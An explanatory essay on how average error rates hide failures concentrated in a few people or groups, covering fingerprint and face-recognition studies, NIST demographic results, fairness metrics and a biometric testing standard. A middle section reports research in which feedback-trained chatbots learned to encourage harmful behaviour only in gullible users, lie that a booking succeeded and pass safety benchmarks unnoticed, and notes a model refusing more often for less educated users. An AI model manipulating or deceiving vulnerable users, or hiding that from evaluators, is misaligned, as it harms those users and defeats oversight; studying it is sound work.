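The largest study of the question used fingerprints. In the early 2000s American officials often said that 2% of people could not give good fingerprints. *The Myth of Goats* (Hicklin, Watson and Ulery, 2005) traced the claim to a 2002 NIST report. That report had found that about 2% of the fingers in an immigration database were too damaged to match, and concluded that about 2% of individuals might be hard to fingerprint. But anybody can give one bad print, so the share of bad fingers doesn't establish the share of people who are hard to fingerprint. The only direct evidence about people came from 100 migrants caught at the Mexican border. Most were manual labourers, and two of the 100 had no usable ridges left. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 4.7%.

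Hicklin and colleagues used ten sets of left and right index fingerprints from each of 6,000 people who had entered the United States at least ten times in the first half of 2004. Two of the more accurate matching programs of the time compared every print with the other nine from the same finger. The researchers called a comparison hard if it scored below a threshold that would accept 1% of strangers, and easy if it passed a threshold that would accept one stranger in a million. The ranges below cover both programs and both fingers.

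| How often the finger was hard or easy to match | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Always hard | 0% |
| Hard more than half the time | 0–0.03% |
| Hard at least a quarter of the time | 0.08–0.32% |
| Hard at least once | 6.3–6.4% |
| Always easy | 77–81% |

A print too poor to match anything spoils every comparison that includes it. Ten prints form 45 pairs, and if b prints are that poor, only (10 − b)(9 − b)/2 pairs can succeed. One bad print ruins 9 pairs (20%), two ruin 17 (38%), and three ruin 24 (53%). Three bad prints out of ten would therefore be enough to make a person hard to match more than half the time. In the second row, at most two of the 6,000 people were that hard to match, which is more impressive than it sounds given how few bad prints it would take.

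Most hard comparisons, then, were caused by a poor print rather than by the finger itself. But according to software that rates image quality, most of the poor prints came from 3.3% of the people. For about one person in 1,000, all ten prints of a finger were poor, which would almost never happen by chance. The matching programs could usually handle these prints anyway. Hicklin and colleagues point out that Doddington defined a goat in absolute terms, as a speaker who is hard to recognise, while the statistical test was relative and showed only whether some speakers are harder to recognise than others. With an accurate system, the hardest person to recognise out of 6,000 can still be recognised nearly every time.

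The 6,000 people were mainly flight crews and business travellers, since few others fly to America ten times in six months. Hicklin and colleagues warned that manual labourers, older people, weaker programs or careless collection would give worse results. The study refutes the general claim about 2% of people, but it does not show that goats are just as rare at a building site or in a care home.

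Two other findings point to causes besides the finger itself. The left index print was hard to match in about 0.7% of cases overall, but in 13% of cases where the right print from the same visit was hard. Dry hands, a dirty scanner or a hurried officer could spoil both prints, as could poor skin on both hands. The two programs also disagreed about which comparisons were hard. One found 0.6% hard and the other 0.7%, with 0.4% hard for both, which is a little under half of the roughly 0.9% that were hard for at least one.

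Disagreement between iris systems can be much greater. Paone and Flynn (2011), in *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, applied three algorithms to the same images. Only one of the three algorithms classified a third of the people as weak users. Another quarter were classified as weak for one eye but not the other. These two groups contained all the potentially weak users, so nobody was classified as weak by all three algorithms and in both eyes. Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, found that changing the settings of a single system could also change the labels. They varied the iris code size, encoding method and threshold across 12 tests on one database. The goats disappeared when the system could leave enough borderline comparisons undecided. Those users would still have no result, so this is the same accounting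 effect as refusing poor pictures.

Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues therefore argued for labelling individual samples, or a user at a particular time, instead of the user. They also objected that if a system gives two samples the same score whichever one it stores, nobody can say which person is the wolf and which is the lamb. This objection holds for many face and iris systems. It applies less to Doddington's voices, because the system compared a short segment with a model trained on two sessions, so swapping the speakers could change the score.

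*Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) reports that pose, blur and noise affect impostor scores, based on tests of two commercial and two open-source face recognition systems. A person can therefore appear to be a different type in a photograph where their head is turned.

A few people have lasting difficulty, such as the two migrants without fingerprint ridges. For most others labeled goats, the difficulty depends on the system, the device and the day as well as the person. To show that it is a property of the person, a tester has to repeat the test on other days and with other systems. An operator who excludes people after one bad session will mostly exclude people without lasting difficulty.

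### How feedback training can single out a few users

Training a chatbot can create a failure that affects only a few people, even if the developer only wanted to please users on average. Biometrics developers, by contrast, do not train systems to fail "goats", the users those systems have trouble recognizing.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to earn as many thumbs-up as possible, and users ask it about habits they are trying to break. In this made-up example, 98% of users reward sound advice and dislike encouragement to give in. The other 2% are susceptible, meaning they like being told to go ahead. The chatbot can behave in three ways.

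| Behaviour | Thumbs-up from most users | Thumbs-up from susceptible users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 95% | 11.7% |
| Sound advice for most, encouragement for the susceptible | 80% | 95% | 80.3% |

Encouraging everyone lowers the chatbot's reward in training, so an obviously harmful chatbot is unlikely to emerge. But encouraging only the susceptible users gets more reward than treating everybody well. The gain is just 1.3 percentage points because there are so few of these users. If there were even fewer, the gain would shrink but stay positive. The chatbot would then learn the harmful behaviour more slowly, but training would still not discourage it.

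The chatbot also needs some way to distinguish susceptible users from others. Let p be the probability, given the conversation, that a user is susceptible. Encouragement then gets a thumbs-up with probability 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p), and sound advice gets one with probability 0.30p + 0.80(1 − p). Encouragement is more likely to get one when p is above 0.70/1.35, or about 52%. Since only 2% of users are susceptible, a clue has to be about 53 times as common among them as among other users to raise p that high. One ambiguous phrase would not be enough evidence, but a long conversation, or a stored memory of earlier ones, might well be.

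Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in a simulation that this can happen. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model decided how those users would rate the replies, and the researchers trained the model on the replies rated especially good or bad. They used the updated model in the next round.

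In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds. The researchers then made only some users susceptible and called them "gameable". Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave appropriate advice to the rest.

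Standard tests did not detect this harm. The trained model scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If a benchmark's questions contain no sign of a gullible user, the model shows only its good behaviour. Even if 2% of the users in a benchmark were gameable and the model harmed all of them, its score would fall by at most two points, which a tester might easily mistake for noise.

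The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data. The therapist remained about as harmful, but its benchmark scores improved, which is arguably worse than no effect.
- They had another model veto harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. But in a setting where users asked for help with a booking and the booking tool failed, the filtered model stopped lying that the booking had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking at all.

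The simulation made targeting easier than it would be in practice. The model received a description of each user at the start, and the feedback came from a language model told how to react. Williams and colleagues report that the exact wording of the descriptions did not matter, and that training on gameable feedback also made larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, more harmful. They did not test real users, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would give such feedback.

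In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This is evidence from a real product for the concern about feedback, but not yet for the concern about targeting. Everyone could see the flattery, which is probably why OpenAI removed it so quickly.

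*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer, and meant to reward honest and harmless ones, also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. So real users do give the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had to simulate. The study does not show that Claude learned to treat susceptible users differently, and users who rate conversations may not be typical.

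### How often it happens in real use

Two companies have published rates. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of serious distress. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes its figures for possible psychosis or mania as 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, these shares come to roughly 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others. OpenAI cautioned that the estimates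 are rough and that the groups overlap.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to read them. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Severe reality distortion potential, for example, means that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Severe vulnerability means that the user seemed to be in acute crisis or unable to judge things properly. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

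| What the company measured | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.01% | Messages |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Severe vulnerability (Anthropic) | About 0.3% | Conversations |
| Severe reality distortion potential (Anthropic) | 0.076% | Conversations |
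| Signs of actual reality distortion (Anthropic) | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Signs of actual distorted actions (Anthropic) | 0.018% | Conversations |

These figures cannot be used to compare ChatGPT with Claude. OpenAI's rates and Anthropic's vulnerability rate describe the user's state, and a user in crisis may still get an excellent reply. Only the distortion rates describe something going wrong. The units also differ. If one of a person's ten conversations in a week is about suicide, that person counts fully towards a weekly rate per user, but only one of the ten conversations counts towards a rate per conversation.

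An average over all conversations also includes software development, which made up about 40% of the conversations with Claude. Fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for healthcare and wellness. The risk also rose with the user's vulnerability, but most highly vulnerable users did not get severe distortion. Even if every severe case of reality distortion had occurred in a conversation with a severely vulnerable user, these cases would make up only 23% of such conversations (0.076 out of 0.33).

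At such low rates, small detection errors matter a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. Over 95% of Sharma and colleagues' ratings were within one level of human ratings. This supports the general pattern, but a conversation that people would call moderate could still count as severe. Some cases were probably missed too, since the first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who act on bad advice often never return to mention it. The researchers regard their rates of actual harm as a lower bound.

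### Scoring an answer by who receives it

Measuring a failure rate requires deciding which replies are bad, and for many questions that depends on the user. Instructions for a five-day fast may be reasonable for a healthy adult but dangerous for somebody who takes insulin or has an eating disorder. A grader who sees only the question and the reply has to imagine the user, and will usually imagine a healthy one.

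Suppose a chatbot gives the same 100 replies to a healthy adult and to a person who takes insulin. A grader who knows nothing about the users passes 95 of the replies. A grader who knows about the insulin fails 20 more, so the chatbot scores 95% for the healthy adult and 75% for the person who takes insulin. If one user in 100 takes insulin, the average score is 94.8%, only 0.2 percentage points below the healthy adult's score.

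OpenAI's mental health tests partly account for the user, because the desired reply depends on the signs of distress in the conversation. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reported that compliance with the desired behaviour in automated tests rose with an updated version of GPT-5, from 27% to 92% in conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. An overall safety score would have hidden the initial 27% for psychosis or mania. The test conversations are not representative of ordinary traffic, so multiplying the remaining 8% by 560,000 users would not give the number who got a bad reply.

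To examine their model's reasoning more directly, Williams and colleagues gave the model two copies of the same user with the same problem, changing only the traits that suggested whether the user was gullible. Any consistent difference between the replies had to come from those traits. The comparison reveals targeting that an average would miss, provided the tester guesses which traits matter.

However, replies to different users should sometimes differ. A chatbot should mention insulin to a user who takes it, for example. A grader who knows each user's circumstances therefore has to judge whether each reply in the pair is good for the person who received it. Without that judgment, penalising every difference would favour a chatbot that ignores what users tell it, and rewarding caution would favour one that refuses to help anyone who seems vulnerable. The second problem is real, since Claude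 3 Opus refused more often when users were presented as less educated, non-native speakers.

A tester should also report failures separately according to whether the user gave the chatbot the relevant information, because the remedies differ even though the harm may be the same. If a user mentions insulin and the chatbot ignores it, the chatbot has clearly made a mistake. If the user never mentions it, the chatbot can only ask, or give a reply that is safe for people in several situations.

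A chatbot must recognise vulnerable users before it can either protect or exploit them. Making a model better at noticing vulnerability is therefore an improvement only if its training also rewards protecting those users.

### Vulnerability in a person, a moment or a conversation

Williams and colleagues treated vulnerability as a fixed trait, making their gameable users gullible or dependent by character. Sharma and colleagues used the term mainly for circumstances, such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or isolation. Many people go through one of these at some point, and most come out of it.

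OpenAI's weekly figures cannot show whether the same people have signs of psychosis or mania every week. The share of users affected over a year could range from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to 52 × 0.07%, or 3.6%, if they are different people every week. The true share must lie in between, because some episodes last for months and others for days. The answer affects what a company should do, because a setting that protects a fixed list of vulnerable accounts might work for the same 0.07% but would do little for people having their first crisis.

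Conversations can also make people more vulnerable. In most of the patterns of reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found, the distortion grew as the conversation continued. Typically a user came with a suspicion, for instance that colleagues were watching them, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user returned with a larger theory. Severe cases of this kind went on for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. A safety test that ends after one reply would record only the first suspicion and a mildly flattering answer. Users also contributed to the distortion, often by actively asking for confirmation.

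These explanations are compatible, since an isolated person may have a bad week and spend it in one very long conversation. Comparing several conversations from each user would show how much each explanation matters, just as comparing ten prints per finger separated bad fingers from bad prints. Sharma and colleagues could not do this because privacy rules limited them to single conversations. A company could do it using only account numbers and the ratings, without anyone reading what users wrote.

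If 100,000 users had ten conversations each, Anthropic's rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion would mean 760 severe conversations. If these were spread randomly across users, about three users would have more than one. If the company found 150 such users, the failures would be concentrated in particular people, or at least in long periods of their lives, and the company would know how many people to look after. If it found three, almost every case would involve a different person, and the company would do better to study what happens within a conversation.

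## Differences between groups that an average conceals

A tester who has only one sample from each person cannot identify the people for whom a system always fails, but can still compare groups, such as men and women or speakers of two languages. Biometric testers call a difference in error rate between such groups a demographic differential. The average error rate over all users can fall while this difference grows.

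Suppose a system fails 1% of the time for 98% of its users and 30% of the time for the other 2%. The developer then replaces it with a version that fails 0.5% of the time for the majority but 50% of the time for the minority.

| Version | Majority (98% of users) | Minority (2% of users) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1% | 30% | 1.58% |
| New | 0.5% | 50% | 1.49% |

If 10,000 users each make one attempt, the new version fails 149 of them instead of 158, but 100 of those 149 belong to the minority, up from 60. Because the majority is 49 times as large, a fall of one percentage point in its failure rate offsets a rise of 49 points in the minority's. A developer who trains a speech recogniser or a language model to minimise its average error makes the same trade-off, usually without noticing. Someone who cares only about the total number of failures should prefer the new version, but they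 need the failure rate for each group to know what trade-off they are making.

### Gender Shades and NIST's 2019 study

The best-known demonstration of such a gap is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested whether three companies' programs could correctly classify people's sex in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. IBM's program was wrong 12.1% of the time.

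| IBM's error rate | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 34.7% | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 7.1% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| All | 20.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% |

The highest error rate was 20.3% when results were grouped only by sex, 22.4% when grouped only by skin type, and 34.7% when grouped by both.

Many people cited this result as evidence against face recognition, which the study did not test. A sex classifier assigns one photograph to a category that its developer built in, whereas a recognition program compares two photographs, usually of people it has never processed before. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested whether recognition programs had similar problems.

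NIST ran 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four American government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshots were labelled with each person's race. The other collections had only the country of birth, so NIST used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race. To measure false matches, NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000 on a separate comparison of mugshots, then applied that threshold to every group.

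False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. They were also more common among women than among men, and more common among children and the elderly than among the middle-aged.

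The two errors have different causes. False non-matches depended heavily on the photography. In mugshots, which police take with equipment standardised to work across races, white and African American people had the lowest rates. In the hurried pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of current results, explains that a camera can produce such a gap by underexposing dark skin, or by pointing up or down at people who are unusually tall or short. An operator can reduce these errors with better lighting and an adjustable camera. False matches also occur between excellent photographs, because the algorithm gives two strangers from one group higher scores than two strangers from another.

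Some of this difference comes from the training distribution. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, these algorithms should have had high false match rates on them too. The gap between women and men is harder to explain this way, because Grother and colleagues found it consistently across algorithms and collections. Women would have to be scarce, or different in some other way, in nearly every developer's training data.

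### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

An operator normally sets one threshold for everyone, since the system usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture. A single threshold gives every group the same error rates only if scores follow the same distribution in each group.

In a made-up example, the scores between strangers follow a normal distribution in two groups, A and B. The spread is the same in both groups, but the average is one standard deviation higher in group B. The threshold is measured in standard deviations above group A's average.

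| Threshold | FMR in group A | FMR in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 110 |

A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate for both groups but increases the ratio between their rates, because the far end of a bell curve falls away steeply. This is part of the reason why false match rates vary so much more between groups than false non-match rates. Operators want a false match rate of one in many thousands, but often tolerate a false non-match rate of around 1%, which is much closer to the middle of the curve. If scores followed a bell curve, a hundredfold gap at a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 would need a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a threefold gap at a false non-match rate of 1% would need a shift of about 0.4. The shifts differ by a factor of about three,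 while the ratios of error rates differ by a factor of 33. Real scores only roughly follow a bell curve, so these figures are approximate.

Researchers can hide the problem by choosing a separate threshold for each group. In the example, a threshold of 4 for group A and 5 for group B gives both groups a false match rate of 1 in 32,000. The researcher then compares the groups' false non-match rates and reports a difference that nobody would experience, because the real system uses one threshold for everyone. Grother and colleagues found this mistake in most academic studies. They advise reporting both error rates for every group at the threshold in use.

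An operator can set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* recommends, but a higher threshold also rejects more genuine matches. Suppose that scores between two pictures of the same person average 7 on the scale above, with the same spread, in both groups. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lowers group B's FMR to 1 in 32,000, but raises the FNMR of both groups from 0.13% to 2.3%.

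Using separate thresholds or models for different groups would avoid this drawback. The international standard on demographic differences, discussed below, calls this differential treatment. But the system would first have to identify each person's group, and anyone it misclassified would get the wrong threshold. An operator who can choose between algorithms may do better to look for one with smaller differences between groups.

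### How searches enlarge the differences

A false match rate of 1 in 740 may sound harmless. If an impostor rarely tries to unlock someone's phone, it may well be. But when software searches a database for one face, it has to reject everyone else in it. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody anyway. If the software makes N independent comparisons, the formula is:

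FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or about N × FMR when the result is small

Grother gives the example of a casino that looks for 500 known cheats with a false match rate of one in a million. Its false positive identification rate is 1 in 2,000, so 10,000 innocent visitors a day would set off about five false alarms.

When false match rates differ between groups, the result also depends on who is in the database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives a formula for this. Let FMRᵢⱼ be the false match rate between a person from group i and a person from group j, and let nⱼ be the number of people from group j in the database. Then, as long as each FMR is small:

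FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + … for every group in the database

NIST works through an invented case in which women and men never match each other.

| Group | People in the database | FMR within the group | FPIR | False positives per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Men | 80,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.8% | 8 |

Women are a fifth of the database but account for 96% of the false positives. (The exact formula gives women an FPIR of 18%, because the approximation is slightly too high at such large values.)

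Current algorithms can have gaps about this large. In the June 2026 talk, Grother plotted results for 38 search algorithms. NIST searched for good-quality application photographs in a database of border-crossing photographs, and set each algorithm's threshold so that about 1 in 500 searches for East European women gave a false positive. In the example Grother highlighted, the rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for East European men. The slide calls the second figure an FMR, but the plot shows search results, so it is an FPIR like the first.

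Part of this 81-fold gap comes from the makeup of the database. According to NIST, it held 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 East European men, so a search for an East Asian woman had about 5.5 times as many chances to match somebody similar. Dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the database gives an estimate of the underlying FMR, which NIST calls the implied FMR. The gap in implied FMR is about 15-fold. The estimate ignores matches between groups, which are much rarer in this test because the regions are far apart.

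The make-up of the database can also hide a difference. NIST reports a false positive identification rate (FPIR) about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and another about 19 times higher for West African women than for East European women. The database held 27,994 East European women but only 10,675 West African women. After adjusting for group size, the gaps are about 60-fold and 50-fold, respectively. A police force with many West African women in its database could therefore see far more false positives than would be expected from the 19-fold figure.

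Error rates for comparing two photographs also differ widely between groups, especially when a tester looks at age, sex and region together. NIST tested a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It found a rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

Other algorithms do much better. For one search algorithm, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of East European women. Some developers adjust the scores so that false positives do not increase with the size of the database, which also reduces the differences between groups. The formula above does not work for these algorithms, so a tester has to run real searches. NIST wrote in December 2025 that some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019, but that leading algorithms, though very accurate, still generally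 have uneven error rates across groups.

Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. The objection is fair for false non-matches, which are more common in poor pictures and may increase more for some groups than for others. It is weaker for false matches, because the differences between groups appear even in good pictures. NIST says poor pictures could make these differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm.

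Who a false positive harms depends on how the system is used. At a pharmacy that checks faces before handing out prescription drugs, nearly everyone is who they claim to be, and a false positive mainly helps an occasional fraudster. At a stadium that searches for banned supporters, nearly everyone is innocent, so false positives fall on bystanders, who may be thrown out or detained. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after a system in its shops produced thousands of false positives.

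### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024) sets common rules for measuring these differences. Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* (2024) reported that other standards, including a new one for biometric passports, were likely to incorporate it.

Before the test, the tester must write a plan that names the groups and error rates of interest, the smallest difference the test should be able to detect, and the number of people needed to detect it. Fixing the groups in advance prevents the tester from searching many groups afterwards and reporting only those that suit the vendor.

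The tester then has to establish who belongs to each group, preferably when collecting the samples. Sex must come from the participant's own report or from DNA. A tester can measure traits that vary continuously, such as age, height and skin lightness, instead of sorting people into categories. ISO/IEC advises against inferring group membership from the biometric sample itself. If a tester judged skin tone from the same photograph that the algorithm compares, an underexposed picture of a light-skinned person could be put in the dark-skinned group and also fail to match. The test would then show a gap between skin tones that was actually caused by differences in lighting. Measuring the person's skin separately avoids this.

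Testers can also calculate differences in the failure-to-enrol rate (FTE), the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) and the time each person needs. In the UK Passport Service trial, for example, the iris enrolment failure rate was 39% for disabled participants and 9–12% for the others, a difference of at least 27 percentage points, or a factor of at least 3.25.

Testers also have to choose and report a threshold, explain how the operator manages it, and estimate the uncertainty of each difference. The standard uses 95% confidence intervals by default. A small group gives a wide interval, so testers may see a gap that is due to chance or miss a real one.

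The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and it includes no guidance on finding the cause of a difference. It covers only recognition, so the sex classifiers in *Gender Shades* would fall outside it. It mentions disease, injury and disability as relevant but does not discuss them explicitly, although disability produced the largest enrolment gap in the passport trial. A tester could therefore follow every rule for sex, age and ethnicity without recruiting anyone with a disability such as a tremor.

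Work on the revision began on 20 January 2025, three months after publication, according to DIN's project page *Information technology*.

### Summarising the differences in one number

NIST's one-to-one results divide people into five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, which makes 50 groups. Buyers who want to compare hundreds of algorithms need a summary, and researchers have proposed several. Three of them apply to one type of error at a time:

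- The worst-to-best ratio is the highest group's error rate divided by the lowest group's.
- The worst-over-geometric-mean ratio is the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, which for n groups is the nth root of all the rates multiplied together.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is the average difference between two groups divided by twice the average rate. It is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if one group has all the errors.

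According to NIST, ISO/IEC 19795-10 mandates the second and third of these for comparisons of more than two groups.

Three further measures combine both types of error. Each uses a weight α between 0 and 1 to set how much false matches count relative to false non-matches.

Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute, proposed the fairness discrepancy rate (FDR). As *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) explains, it is based on the largest differences between groups at a given threshold:

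FDR = 1 − [α × largest difference in FMR + (1 − α) × largest difference in FNMR]

NIST's inequity rate uses ratios instead of differences:

Inequity rate = (worst-to-best ratio of FMR)^α × (worst-to-best ratio of FNMR)^(1 − α)

The third is the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), which *Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI)* (2024) describes as a fairness measure inspired by the Gini coefficient:

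GARBE = α × Gini of FMR + (1 − α) × Gini of FNMR

The following example compares two systems. In both, groups 1, 2 and 3 have equal error rates and group 4 does worse.

| System | FMR, groups 1–3 | FMR, group 4 | FNMR, groups 1–3 | FNMR, group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.5% |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1% | 3% |

With α set to 0.5, the measures give these results:

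| Measure | Value if groups are equal | System A | System B | More equal system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best ratio, FMR | 1 | 100 | 2 | B |
| Worst-to-best ratio, FNMR | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | A |
| Worst over geometric mean, FMR | 1 | 31.6 | 1.7 | B |
| Worst over geometric mean, FNMR | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | A |
| Gini, FMR | 0 | 0.96 | 0.20 | B |
| Gini, FNMR | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | A |
| Fairness discrepancy rate | 1 | 0.997 | 0.990 | A |
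| Inequity rate | 1 | 12.2 | 2.4 | B |
| GARBE | 0 | 0.54 | 0.27 | B |

System A scores better on the fairness discrepancy rate, even though it falsely matches strangers 100 times as often in group 4 as in the other groups. That gap is only 0.099 percentage points, so it affects the score much less than the 2-point gap in system B's FNMR. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) applied the fairness discrepancy rate and the inequity rate to real error rates, noted this problem of scale, and proposed GARBE as a remedy.

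But no combined measure can show which system is fairer, because that depends on how the system is used. If it unlocks phones, people in group 4 may prefer A, which rejects them half as often. If the police use it to search a large database, the same people should prefer B. Summarising FMR and FNMR separately, as NIST does, is therefore better.

Measures based on ratios become unstable when a group has almost no errors. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 same-person comparisons in each of four groups. Groups 2, 3 and 4 have ten false non-matches each, and group 1 has two, one or none.

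| Errors in group 1 | Worst-to-best ratio | Worst over geometric mean | Gini | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.9 points |
| 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.33 | 1.0 points |

A single blurred picture can halve the worst-to-best ratio, and if one group has no errors, the tester cannot calculate either of the first two measures. The Gini coefficient and the largest difference change much less. Zero errors in 1,000 independent comparisons are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, so the true ratio may be only a little over 3. Reporting an interval for the ratio is better than adding a small arbitrary number to each count, because the number chosen would largely determine the result.

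Two of the measures can also improve when more people are badly served. If groups 2 and 3 in system A had the same high FMR as group 4, the worst-over-geometric-mean ratio would fall from 31.6 to 3.2, and the Gini coefficient from 0.96 to 0.33. Both measures are most sensitive to one group that does much worse than the rest, so they are useful for finding tail failures but misleading about how many people those failures affect. A system that failed 30% of the time in every group would get a perfect score on all the measures. A buyer therefore also needs the error rate of the worst-served group (the worst-group error) and the size of that group.

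### Groups that nobody has labelled

All of these measures require a tester to know which groups to compare. A system can have equal error rates for men and women, old and young, and every region of birth, but still fail people who share a trait nobody recorded.

The labelled groups can be too broad. NIST combines people born in Benin, Ghana, Liberia, Nigeria, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Togo into one West African group, partly to get enough photographs. It has no data on ethnic groups within those countries, although Nigeria alone has Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many others. If an algorithm did badly on one of these groups, the West African figure would conceal it, just as a global average conceals the results for West Africa.

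Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model had a 0.87 probability of giving a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than one without, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

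A radiologist then marked which of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 for those patients but only 0.77 for those without a drain, apparently because it had learned to rely partly on the drain. The patients without one most needed the software, because their doctors might not yet have noticed the problem. Comparisons by age, sex or race are not designed to find this gap, and the researchers found it only because someone with medical knowledge thought to look for drains.

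Software can help find groups on which a system fails. *Domino* (2022), by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, describes a method for images. First, a model trained on pictures and captions turns each test image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The method then looks for clusters of similar images on which the tested system makes similar mistakes. Finally, it searches for a phrase that describes each cluster, which a person can check. The researchers tried it on 1,235 failing subsets that they already knew about, and it correctly identified 36% of them, which was 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

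Any method that examines many subsets will also find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time for everyone, and a program checks 1,000 subsets of 50 people each. The subsets will average half a failure each, but about 14 of them will have three or more, an apparent failure rate of at least 6%. The tester should test each suspicious subset again on 50 new people. The second test will usually show no failures or one if the true rate is 1%, and about ten if it is 20%.

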